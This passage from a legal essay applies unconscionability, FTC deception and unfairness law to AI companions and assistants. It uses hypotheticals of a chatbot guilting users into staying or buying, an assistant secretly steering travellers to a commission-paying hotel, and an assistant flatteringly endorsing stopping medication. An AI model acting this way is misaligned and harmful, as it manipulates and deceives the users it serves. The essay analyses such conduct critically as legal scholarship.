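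In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a federal appeals court held that courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, and told the trial court to decide whether the contract in this case was unconscionable. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) quotes the appeals court's definition of unconscionability, which combines "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party with terms that unreasonably favour the other.

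Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted in some form, gives courts a similar power over sales of goods. A judge who finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable when the parties made it can refuse to enforce the whole contract, strike out the clause or limit its effect. Courts have also applied the section to insurance, leases and guarantees.

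Judges usually look for two kinds of defect. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the stronger party obtained agreement, for example through a take-it-or-leave-it offer or a term buried in a long printed form. Substantive unconscionability concerns the terms themselves, such as an extreme price or a clause that puts an unreasonable risk on the customer. Williams had a procedural complaint about the obscure clause and a substantive one about losing years of purchases over one unpaid stereo.

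A customer generally has to show both a procedural problem and a harsh term, but many courts use a sliding scale, on which strong evidence of one makes up for weak evidence of the other. Cheong and Zou give the example of *Carboni v. Arrospide* (1991), in which a borrower who could not get a loan elsewhere had agreed to pay 200% interest, ten times the standard rate, on $99,000. The California Court of Appeal said the term was so harsh that the loan could be unconscionable even if the procedural problem was slight.

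The sliding scale works less well for a chatbot that uses bad methods to obtain small things. If a companion makes a user feel guilty until he buys a $5 add-on, the procedure is terrible but the price is trivial, so a court would probably enforce the sale. If the companion says it will be hurt when the user logs off, there may be no contract term to examine.

### Special disadvantage

Australian judges developed their version from equity, the body of law that English courts created to correct unfair results under strict legal rules. The leading case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). The Amadios, an elderly Italian couple with limited written English, mortgaged a building they owned to guarantee the debts of their son's company. They believed the guarantee was limited to $50,000 and six months, but it had no such limits. The bank knew the company was in serious trouble and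 had helped it look solvent by choosing which of its cheques to pay. A bank manager brought the documents to the couple's house, and they signed without independent advice. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, set the guarantee aside.

The Amadios were in much the same position as the wives in *Etridge*, but the test concerned the bank's own behaviour, so they did not have to show that their son had abused their trust. As Cheong and Zou explain, the weaker party must have a special disadvantage, meaning a condition or circumstance that seriously affects their ability to judge their own best interests. The stronger party must know of the disadvantage and exploit it. Unequal bargaining power is not enough. Once the weaker party has proved these things, the stronger party must show that the transaction was fair, just and reasonable.

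Emotional dependence can be a special disadvantage. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), a solicitor was infatuated with a woman who did not return his feelings. She told him she was about to lose her home and would kill herself, and he bought her a house. The trial judge found that she had manufactured the crisis, and the High Court upheld the order that she give the house back. The solicitor understood what he was signing, so the case helps AI companion users who are neither old nor ill.

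English courts apply a broadly similar test but require a bargain that is "overreaching and oppressive". Singapore's courts require a grave physical, mental or emotional infirmity.

Proving what the stronger party knew can be difficult, as *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013) shows. Harry Kakavas lost $20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's casino over about 14 months. Crown had attracted him with trips on its private jet and rebates on his losses, and it knew that he had once had himself banned from the casino because of his gambling. The High Court unanimously rejected his claim. It held that he could look after his own interests, since he negotiated hard over the terms of his play and sometimes chose to stay away. It also held that Crown had not knowingly exploited him, and that it is not enough for a casino to be indifferent to a customer's vulnerability or to fail to realise it when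 it should have. The court looked for "a predatory state of mind", though Cheong and Zou note that later decisions have left the status of this extra requirement uncertain.

This would be a serious obstacle for a user who sued the company behind a chatbot. The company might hold thousands of messages showing that he was desperate, but no employee would have read them. Deliberately ignoring an obvious vulnerability counts as knowledge, but failing to read millions of private conversations is hardly the same, and users would have good reason to object if staff did read them.

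Cheong and Zou propose that courts ask whether a company knew, or should have known, that its system was likely to impair the ability of a whole class of users to protect their interests, rather than what it knew about one customer. They describe an insurer that prices travel policies with a machine learning model, using weather patterns and social media sentiment. The model may quote different prices for identical inputs, and it leaves no record of how it set them. The insurer should foresee arbitrary results that customers cannot challenge. If it does not monitor the model or give customers a meaningful explanation, a court could treat it as knowing of their disadvantage and treat its failure to add safeguards as exploitation.

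The proposal deals well with the unread messages. A company that sells companionship to lonely people can foresee that some will become dependent, even if it doesn't know which ones. But the proposal goes too far in suggesting that the opacity of the model may itself put users at a special disadvantage. Hardly anyone can explain how a large neural network produced a particular sentence or price, so nearly every user would qualify, and "special" would mean very little. A traveller can also judge whether a policy is worth $80 without knowing how the insurer set the price. The argument is stronger where the system affects the judgment that customers would use to protect themselves, as a companion may after months of intimate conversation.

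### The college that removed its safeguards

The Australian Consumer Law, a national statute, avoids some of these difficulties. Section 21 prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable". Parliament stated that the older equitable doctrine does not limit the section, and that the section can apply to "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" whether or not anyone identifies an individual victim. The most important decision on such systems is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024).

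Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which taught online diploma courses in subjects such as business and project management. The Australian government paid students' fees directly to colleges. Students then owed the government that amount plus a 20% loan fee, which they repaid through the tax system once they earned enough. Each unit of a course had a census date, the last day a student could withdraw without owing anything. The college set it two weeks after the unit began. Full courses cost between A$13,000 and A$20,000 at times during the period in dispute.

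The college recruited most of its students through sales agents, who earned commission only when a student passed a census date. This gave agents a reason to sign up people who did not understand the debt, or who lacked the literacy or the computer they needed for the course. The college knew this happened often and had two safeguards against it. Staff telephoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent was no longer present, to check that they understood the commitment and could do the course. The college also withdrew students before the first census date if they had not engaged with the course and staff could not reach them.

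In 2015 enrolments fell. Agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult" and had begun taking students to other colleges. On 7 September the college abolished both safeguards. Agents could now start the telephone call themselves and stay with the applicant during it, and students nobody could reach remained enrolled.

| | About ten months before the change | About three months after it |
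|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of these with no login to the course | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of these with no unit completed | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees the college claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

More than $46 million of the fees in the last row came from enrolments in which the student never logged in. The college stopped enrolling students only in December 2015, after the government capped its loans for the following year. It kept claiming fees until September 2016 for those already enrolled.

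The college argued that unconscionability does not cover imperfect systems or carelessness, and that it had never intended its agents to misbehave. All seven judges rejected its appeal. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that a court can take account of a foreseeable increase in undetected misconduct "without need for any intention that the misconduct occur", and two other judges agreed with them on this point. They added that the misconduct was hardly a risk in the ordinary sense, because the college knew it was already common. The college had taken advantage of the students by keeping them enrolled and claiming the money.

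Justices Gordon and Edelman went further. Drawing on the work of the legal scholar Elise Bant, they inferred the college's intention from the system itself. In their view, the college meant to enrol more unsuitable students, because that was how the new process would increase its revenue.

The college's other defences also failed. It pointed out that it trained its agents, required them by contract to be honest and kept a register of complaints, but the lower courts found no evidence that any of its officers believed these measures protected students effectively. Government guidelines did not expressly require colleges to withdraw students they could not reach, which the trial judge considered relevant but not decisive. He accepted that people are "free to make our own bad decisions", but most of the unreachable students probably did not know they were enrolled.

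Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the parent company, was also liable. He knew about the agents, the safeguards and the commercial reason for removing them. The court held that this knowledge was enough, whether or not he thought of the conduct as unconscionable.

### Removing a safeguard from a companion

Suppose the developer of an AI companion uses a filter to catch replies that make users feel guilty about leaving, and knows from its own tests that the filter prevents most of them. The developer has already received complaints from users who lost sleep because they felt unable to say goodbye. In an experiment, people talk for 9% longer without the filter, so the developer removes it to increase engagement and subscription renewals.

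Like the college, the developer knows about the harm, knows that the safeguard works, and removes it because it is bad for business. It cannot excuse itself by saying that it never told the model to pressure anyone. Its position is worse in one respect, because its own product applies the pressure, while the college could blame independent agents. Justice Gleeson suggested a standard that the regulator could have relied on against the college, namely that a supplier should not weaken its protections against unfair tactics to make money at the expense of customers who will probably suffer financially. The companion's developer has done this, except that its users' losses are mostly not financial.

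The evidence would also be similar. Justice Gordon's examples of evidence that can show a system of conduct include internal scripts, criteria for pay and promotion, audit results and "default settings on automated programs". For a chatbot, a regulator would look for the results of the experiment, the message approving the change, and any bonus that depended on engagement.

But the harm is much harder to establish. Every student who passed a census date acquired a debt, and most got nothing in return. The companion's users get conversations many of them enjoy, and the harm to each may be a late night and a bad mood. The 86.5% figure was damaging because it showed that most of the students had no interest in the courses. A companion's records would show users coming back every day. The developer would present this as satisfaction, and some of it would be, but the records alone could not show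 how much.

The developer might also have a decent reason for the change, such as that the filter was blocking harmless fiction too. The trial judge in the college's case said that "the situation would have been quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students but misjudged how. A developer that replaced a clumsy filter with one it reasonably expected to work better should therefore avoid liability, even if the new one turned out worse. Much would depend on what its staff wrote down at the time.

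A rival that never built a filter is in a stronger legal position than it deserves. The court treated the college's knowledge of what its safeguards had achieved as an important part of the case, and a company that has never tried a safeguard has no such knowledge. If the law punished only the removal of safeguards, cautious companies would be wise not to try any. Cheong and Zou would also hold a company responsible if it recognised a risk of exploitation and failed to introduce safeguards. That seems right, although a regulator would find such a case harder to prove without figures from before and after a change.

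### The price of the lifetime plan

The lonely man of 79 who paid $6,000 for a lifetime plan has a stronger claim based on the contract's terms than the user who could not say goodbye. Under the American test, a court would compare the price with what other customers paid and what other companies charge. If lifetime access to similar companions cost $300, he would have paid 20 times the going rate, a larger multiple than in *Carboni*. The meaning of "lifetime" also matters. If the small print lets the company close the service at any time without a refund, he has paid many years in advance and bears the whole risk that the company will not last that long.

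The procedural side is weaker. He probably could not negotiate, but few people negotiate over software, and he could have kept paying $20 a month, while the borrower in *Carboni* had no real alternative. His best argument is surprise, if the companion brought up the plan during an emotional conversation and the company put the closure clause in a document he had no reason to open. On a sliding scale, that surprise might be enough if the price was 20 times the normal one, but probably not if competitors charge about the same. Section 2-302 also limits the court to the circumstances when he signed, so it could consider the eight months of conversation before the sale but not a decision to shut the service a year later.

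Under *Amadio*, the price would matter less than his state of mind. Being 79 is not a special disadvantage, and loneliness alone may not be one either. He would need to show that he had become so dependent on the companion that he could not properly judge whether to buy, as Diprose could not when he bought the house. The company would cite *Kakavas* and say that no employee had heard of him. This defence would be much less convincing if the company's software had labelled him "highly attached" and offered the plan mainly to users with that label, because targeting the weakest customers looks predatory even when the sorting is automatic.

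Section 21 could apply to the company without any of this evidence about him. The Australian regulator could examine how the company sells the plan to everyone and ask the court for a financial penalty. A 45-year-old widower who bought the same plan would benefit equally from that action. The statute lists matters for the court to consider where relevant, including unfair tactics, the price of equivalent services elsewhere, and any unreasonable failure to disclose risks that the customer would not notice.

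### Objections to relying on unconscionability

Some scholars think American consumers should use the doctrine more. Boliek (2022), in *Upgrading Unconscionability*, argues that it can protect people against one-sided online contracts, including those of Facebook, TikTok and Uber. She collected more than 7,000 court decisions and analysed 814 in detail. Cheong and Zou quote her finding of "a small but significant success rate" for claims about certain online terms. Boliek also proposes legislation to refocus the doctrine on digital contracts where necessary, which suggests that she does not expect judges to do this alone.

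Zipursky and Takhshid (2025) argue in *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* that this strategy will backfire. Traditionally, unconscionability concerns shocking injustice to the person in court, and *Williams* fits because one poor woman stood to lose almost everything she had bought. Most online terms do a little harm to many people. If consumers' lawyers call such terms unconscionable, judges will look for something shocking, fail to find it and enforce the terms.

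Zipursky and Takhshid's main example is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had to pay $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free, and their contract barred them from joining a class action. California's courts treated such clauses as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. Zipursky and Takhshid disagree with the result but accept Justice Scalia's point that California's rule was not really about unconscionability, since its purpose was to stop companies from escaping consumer law, not to rescue the Concepcions from an oppressive bargain.

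If a chatbot company made users waive claims for psychological harm, users challenging the waiver would rely less on unconscionability than on public policy, a separate ground for refusing to enforce a contract. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence. The California Supreme Court struck out the clause without asking whether it was shocking. It considered, among other things, whether the service was a practical necessity, whether customers could pay more to keep their rights, and whether they were under the provider's control. Courts commonly enforce similar clauses for risky hobbies. *Tunkl* would be a promising argument against the waiver if the chatbot were sold as therapy, but a less certain one if it were a companion sold as entertainment.

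This criticism is persuasive for American contract law, and it explains why a $5 guilt trip falls outside the doctrine. It is much weaker against section 21, which lets a regulator sue over a whole system without any customer having to show that their own bargain was outrageous.

The word's vagueness is a problem in both countries. In the college's case, Justice Edelman repeated the complaint that "unconscionable" is as useful to a lawyer as "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. He recalled a 2019 case about a trader who sold goods on credit to Aboriginal customers, many of whom could not read, at up to three times their market value. The trader also kept their bank cards and PINs. The High Court decided by four to three that this was not unconscionable, partly because the majority thought the arrangement suited the customers' own preferences and customs. Justice Steward would still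 require serious moral wrongdoing, which he calls "moral obloquy", whereas Chief Justice Gageler wrote in the 2019 case that he regretted having used the phrase.

If senior judges can disagree this much about the same facts, a developer can't be expected to train a model or instruct a sales team with the word "unconscionable" alone. Justice Gleeson's more practical approach would require whoever brings a case to name the specific standard the firm broke, so that the other side can dispute it and later courts can refine it. Her standard on weakening protections is specific enough for a product manager to follow, but applying it to an AI companion would still require deciding how much lost sleep or distress is equivalent to a student's debt.

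## Deception: misleading by true statements and undisclosed steering

Deception should be easier for developers to work with than unconscionability, because it has three fairly definite elements and does not require a harsh bargain. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. In its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC explained how it applies the ban.

The FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or how they use the product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, which makes the test easier to apply to chatbots.

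### True statements that mislead

In the 1980s, Kraft advertised that each slice of its processed cheese contained five ounces of milk, and stressed how much children need calcium. The milk claim was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. Sayyed, a former FTC official, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the FTC can find an implied claim just by reading an advertisement if the claim is reasonably clear. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as surveys, of how consumers understood the advertisement.

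The FTC judges an advertisement or sales practice by its net impression, meaning the overall impression it creates. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the defendants mailed small checks, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Accurate fine print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed the check was agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one, and the fees appeared on their telephone bills. Fewer than 1% ever logged on. The appeals court held that a mailing can mislead through its net impression even if it contains truthful disclosures.

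The lifetime plan could fail this test. If the companion offers "lifetime access" for $6,000 but the terms let the company close the service whenever it likes, the accuracy of those terms is a poor defence. A reviewer also has to read the whole conversation. Every sentence about the $240 hotel is true, but together they imply that the assistant chose it for the traveller's benefit.

### Reasonable consumers and material points

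Companies are not responsible for every odd interpretation of what they say. In a 1963 decision, the FTC observed that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that bakers elsewhere can still sell it under that name. The FTC also does not usually pursue puffery, vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary customers do not take literally. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

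If a company aims its marketing at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. The 1983 statement gives the example of a company selling a cure to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. The FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. So if a company promotes an AI companion to recently bereaved people as someone who will "always be there", the FTC should ask what a reasonable bereaved person would take that to mean.

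Chatbots complicate this because they can adapt to each user. A general assistant may not be advertised to any particular group, but still change its sales pitch when a user mentions a divorce. The sensible approach would be to judge that pitch by its likely effect on a reasonable person going through a divorce. This would extend the 1983 statement, which mainly concerned audiences a seller had picked in advance.

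Materiality is usually the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something its customers don't care about. It also presumes that claims about health, safety and performance are material, but it has promised to be especially cautious with some other implied claims. A consumer who would have chosen differently without the deception has suffered enough harm to establish materiality, whereas the FTC's separate power over unfair practices requires substantial injury.

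### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

Most of the FTC's early AI cases concerned what companies claimed their products could do. In 2025, for example, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though tests on general writing found it 53% accurate. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement with a broader theory of deception, under which a company deceives users if it secretly designs an AI system to pursue aims they do not expect.

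President Trump ordered the FTC to produce a statement in December 2025. The FTC missed its March 2026 deadline, according to Tech Policy Press, although some websites describe a statement from that month. The commissioners approved the July proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), by two votes to none and took comments until the end of that month. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

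The FTC first argues that AI companies have told consumers in their marketing, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answers that technology and resources allow. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, lists some of the evidence, including Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC adds that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them further.

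Secret steering defeats this expectation. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". A company would be equally liable whatever its motive, including making money, avoiding public criticism or complying with a state law. The FTC accepts that AI systems serve several aims at once and that consumers often expect this. It treats the steering as material, largely because people rely on the answers.

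A company can avoid liability by telling users about the other aim. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC would require a clear and conspicuous disclosure but gives little guidance on what would be adequate. The disclosure would have to be as prominent and persistent as the impression it corrects, and a clause in the terms of service would not be enough.

The FTC treats hallucinations, meaning false answers that result from a model's technical limits, differently from deliberate steering. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) objects that this departs from the FTC's past practice. The objection has some merit, because a company that guarantees correct drug doses misleads its customers if the doses are wrong, whatever caused the mistake. But the distinction makes sense if the company promised only to try its best, because secretly pursuing a different aim breaks that promise and an honest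 mistake does not.

The assistant that endorses a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medication falls between the two. Nobody at the company wanted it to agree, so at first its agreement looks like a technical failure. But suppose the company learns that training on user ratings makes its assistant agree with harmful plans, and keeps the training method because agreement brings users back. If it still advertises frank advice, it is hiding a design aim from users, and the FTC's theory should apply.

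### Objections to the proposal

In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue on behalf of a technology policy think tank that the FTC has not shown what consumers expect. They regard the companies' slogans as puffery. They trace the 90% figure to a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report that found 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. The other users may have trusted the system's design, but they may also have been busy or lazy. Sayyed makes a similar point, and adds that people who rely on an AI system may well expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

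The FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe when a company leaves something out. Few travellers would expect an assistant to prefer a more expensive hotel because of a secret payment, and the FTC should not need a survey to establish that. It is much less clear what people expect of the training behind an answer about history or politics. This reasoning therefore supports a case about a particular hidden interest, but not a single presumption for the whole industry.

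Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that there is no neutral model from which to measure distortion. A newly trained model reproduces patterns in text, and developers have to make many choices about its behaviour before anyone can use it. Individual facts in its answers can be right or wrong, but the groups think it makes no more sense to call the whole model accurate than to call a search engine's ranking accurate. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or display a prominent warning about their ideology.

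This is a strong objection to policing political slant. But the FTC can prove deception without a neutral model if it can compare what a company led people to believe with what the company did. Sayyed suggests limiting the theory to what investigators can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. Investigators can also verify a secret commission. The three groups themselves accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injuries.

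TechFreedom's main objection is that AI answers are usually non-commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. Szóka and his co-authors also discuss a 2020 decision in a case against Agora Financial, which sold a book about treating diabetes. The court would not assess the book's medical theories, but it let the FTC challenge advertising claims that the method had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, when part of it was about diet, and that science had proven it could reverse diabetes in 28 days.

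*Agora* suggests a workable boundary. The FTC could act if a company falsely advertised that its assistant accepted no payments from hotels, but it should not decide whether the assistant's account of slavery was balanced. Some cases would be harder, because a chatbot can give advice and advertise a product in the same sentence. But TechFreedom concedes that when an AI system recommends products because of a hidden financial interest, "such surreptitious advertising may, of course, be deceptive". Courts have begun to consider the wider question of how far free speech protects chatbot companies against lawsuits.

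In a related objection to disclosure, TechFreedom argues that the government can require factual, uncontroversial statements about commercial products but generally cannot make companies confess to a political bias they deny. Sayyed's answer is to let companies describe their aims accurately in their own words. A company would have trouble presenting a factual statement such as "We earn a commission if you book this hotel" as a forced political opinion.

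Sayyed also criticises the proposal for being selective. The FTC's examples mostly concern equity and left-wing ideology, and it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the law does not protect. But a user also doesn't get what they asked for when an assistant refuses a request for an undisclosed safety reason. The FTC could reply that most people expect safety limits, but it would need evidence. Sayyed would apply the same test to every undisclosed aim, whatever its politics. The test requires evidence that consumers had a specific expectation, and the departure from that expectation must be material. This version is better because a future FTC with different politics could not choose its own list of suspect aims.

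Finally, TechFreedom expects competition to solve much of the problem, since people can put the same question to several AI services and compare the answers. This works reasonably well for a political question but less well for the hotel. A traveller who has to check every recommendation against three other assistants gains little from using one, and those assistants might be earning commissions too.

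### The claim to override state law

The FTC also used the proposal to challenge Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which regulates automated decisions and is due to take effect in revised form in January 2027. The FTC believes companies may deceive users by distorting accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination. In its press release, the FTC (2026) described such a law as "impliedly preempted" wherever it clashes with federal regulation. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, for example because nobody could comply with both.

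*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a privacy research and advocacy group, rejects both steps of this argument. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a company that complies does not mislead them. The group cites a poll in which 75% of people wanted proof of non-discrimination from any company that uses AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It also argues that only Congress could displace these state laws, and that Congress has tried and failed to do so.

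The FTC's best answer to the first point is that people can support a law without knowing that it has changed the answer they are reading. If a company altered a factual answer to reduce its legal risk and still advertised its answers as completely accurate, users might well be misled. On the second point, the FTC can say that Section 5 is an act of Congress, so any preemption would come from the statute, not the policy statement.

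Neither answer is enough to support the preemption claim, because the FTC's own remedy, disclosure, removes the conflict. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that companies may be able to avoid deception through "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of" their models. Sayyed points out that a company could therefore follow Colorado's law and tell users how it affects the system. He also notes that courts give limited weight to an agency's views on preemption when it announces them outside formal rulemaking.

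### The paid recommendation, with and without disclosure

The hotel case does not depend on the more controversial parts of the proposal. Anyone who asks for a quiet hotel near a conference will assume that the assistant chose one because it is quiet and nearby. The company lets the traveller keep a false belief about why the assistant recommended the $240 hotel by not disclosing the commission. The FTC has long taken the same view of search engines that mix paid results with ordinary ones without labelling them.

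Even if everybody knows that travel websites earn commissions, as the company could argue, a traveller would not know from this that the website recommended the more expensive of two equal hotels to earn more. The omission is also material, because a traveller who knew the reason would probably ask about cheaper hotels and save $60 a night.

Whether disclosure cures the deception depends on what it reveals and where the traveller sees it.

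| What the company discloses | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Deceptive |
| The commission, in the terms of service | Still deceptive, because few travellers will see it |
| "We may earn money from bookings", in small type below the chat | Probably still deceptive, because it does not reveal that the money affected the choice |
| "We recommend this hotel partly because it pays us more", beside the recommendation | Probably not deceptive |
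| The same notice, with the equal hotel at $180 | Not deceptive, and the traveller can easily avoid the extra cost |

The fourth version would satisfy deception law without making the advice any better. A traveller in a hurry might read the notice, assume the difference is small and book the expensive hotel anyway. Some scholars want AI advisers to owe a duty of loyalty, which would go further and require the company to stop favouring the hotel that pays it.

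The experiment by Smith and colleagues gives some reason to think that prominent disclosure works, since labels shown throughout the conversation made a chatbot much less persuasive. Companies may prefer one short notice at the end, but that would do little about a shopping assistant that had already steered the customer through its choice of questions. If an AI agent books a hotel by itself, the traveller may never see the notice, so the company would have to get the traveller's approval before the agent pays.

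### A plea that misleads nobody

The companion that says it will be hurt if the user logs off is much harder to fit into the three elements. Suppose the user is a software engineer who knows that the companion is a program and that the company profits from long conversations, and who does not believe the program feels anything. If she still feels guilty and stays for another 40 minutes, the FTC cannot point to any false belief she holds.

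One reply is that "I'll be hurt" is a false claim. The companion has told the user that it has feelings, and the company has no good evidence that it does. Some users will believe it, especially if the company advertises the companion as a friend that truly cares. Children and very lonely adults may be more likely to believe it, and if the company markets to them, the FTC can consider how a reasonable member of that group would understand the plea. The claim could also be material, because a user who thinks they are hurting someone may stay longer or keep paying.

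This argument could succeed against some companies. The FTC would have the best chance if surveys showed that a significant minority of reasonable users believed the feelings were real, and if the company's advertising encouraged that belief. The company would reply that its users know they are taking part in fiction, and that nobody sues a film studio because an actor only pretended to cry. That reply would be stronger for a role-playing app than for a companion marketed as a real relationship.

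Even when the argument succeeds, it leads to the wrong remedy. The company could display a permanent notice that the companion is software and has no feelings. This would probably cure the deception, since nobody would then have good reason to believe the plea, but the plea might still work. People cry at films while knowing that the characters do not exist, and the engineer felt guilty without believing anything false. The company could also replace the claim about feelings with "You're going already? We were having such a nice time." This would put much the same pressure on the user, and it would be hard to show that it misled anyone.

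The plea would be objectionable even if it were true. Janice's father may really have been sick with fear about her trip, but he was still using her guilt to get his way. If future AI companions had feelings, "I'll be hurt if you go" might be honest, but a company that trained them to say it whenever a user tried to leave would be manipulating its customers just as much.

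## Unfairness: the injury test and the dark-pattern cases

A practice can be unfair under Section 5 even if it misleads nobody, so unfairness looks like a better fit than deception for the companion that tells its user it will be hurt. But the FTC has to prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause serious harm. The agency's best-known recent cases concern dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they did not intend or would not make if the options were presented plainly. In most of these cases, the design was a button or a menu, and the harm was an unwanted charge.

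### The three-part test

Congress wrote the modern test into section 45(n) of title 15 of the US Code in 1994. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury.

These conditions come from the FTC's 1980 letter to two senators. Since 1964 the agency had used three looser factors: whether a practice injured consumers, whether it violated public policy, and whether it was unethical or unscrupulous. An FTC official later acknowledged in a speech that the agency had misused its power in the 1970s to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy, and that this had alarmed Congress. In the 1980 letter, the FTC made injury the main consideration and promised not to rely on unethical conduct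 alone. Section 45(n) went further and reduced public policy to supporting evidence.

The FTC still uses unfairness rarely, and mostly in egregious cases. In *The Folklore of Unfairness*, Herrine (2021) describes the standard explanation that self-righteous officials tried a broad version in the 1970s and failed spectacularly. Herrine regards this story as folklore, but officials who believe it will probably hesitate to bring a case in which the injuries are guilt and lost sleep.

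Most substantial injuries involve money, although unwarranted risks to health and safety also count. The FTC wrote in 1980 that emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", and gave the example of an advertisement that offends some viewers. In a footnote, it allowed that emotional harm might count in extreme cases where someone can clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and compared the federal law that bans harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. In another footnote, it accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which is more helpful to users of cheap subscriptions.

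The FTC normally expects consumers to protect themselves by comparing products and choosing well, but it intervenes when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". Its 1980 examples include withholding important price information, coercing customers, and exercising undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as by offering fake cures to cancer patients. The FTC admitted that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, so it promised to act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. That standard is hard for a single chatbot message to meet.

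The FTC weighs the benefits of a practice by looking at its net effect. It also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

### Fortnite's buttons

Fortnite is free to play, but its maker, Epic Games, has earned billions of dollars selling virtual costumes, dance moves and similar extras. In December 2022 the FTC accused Epic of charging players for things they had not meant to buy. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, and the FTC made the order final in March 2023.

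An FTC staff post describes the designs. On a phone, the button to preview an item was very close to the button to buy it, and a single tap completed the purchase. On a PlayStation, the square button bought some items but only previewed others. Epic also saved the account's payment card by default, so a child could buy the game's currency by pressing one button. One parent complained that a 10-year-old could easily spend almost $500. If customers disputed a charge with their card company, Epic locked them out of their accounts and everything else they had paid for.

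Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Its fraud consultant recommended asking for the card's security code, but Epic billed millions of transactions before it started asking. Employees also suggested a confirmation screen, which Epic rejected partly because it might reduce "impulse purchases". The employee who helped design the refund process put the refund link in an obscure place and reported that "not a single player found this option" in the latest round of testing. He asked whether he should make it easier to find, and a superior told him it was perfect where it was.

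That exchange is unusually good evidence of manipulation because the company had measured the effect of its design, and a manager had preferred the version that nobody could use to a proposed fix. So the FTC did not need to work out what any particular player was thinking.

Kelley Drye's *Two Epic Cases from the FTC*, a law firm analysis, notes that the complaint had two counts, one about unfair billing and one about the locked accounts. Neither relied on a special statute about subscriptions or children. This makes Epic the clearest modern example of a dark-pattern case based on unfairness, although no court tested the theory because Epic settled.

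Epic paid another $275 million in a separate settlement. That case mainly enforced a children's privacy law, but the FTC also alleged that Epic acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default, which put children and teenagers in risky contact with strangers. This matters for AI companions because the alleged injury was not financial and came from conversation.

### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

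In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon and several of its executives over how people joined and left Prime, a subscription for fast delivery and streaming video that costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), shoppers on their way to the checkout saw a prominent orange button with a label such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it enrolled them in Prime, even if they never bought the item in their basket. To refuse, they had to find a less conspicuous link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

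A customer could join with one or two clicks, but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to leave. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process Iliad, and the FTC thought the name fit because Homer's epic is about a long and arduous war. The button marked "End Membership" only opened the first of three further pages, with reminders, discounts and warnings about lost benefits. On the last page, only the fifth of five options cancelled the membership immediately.

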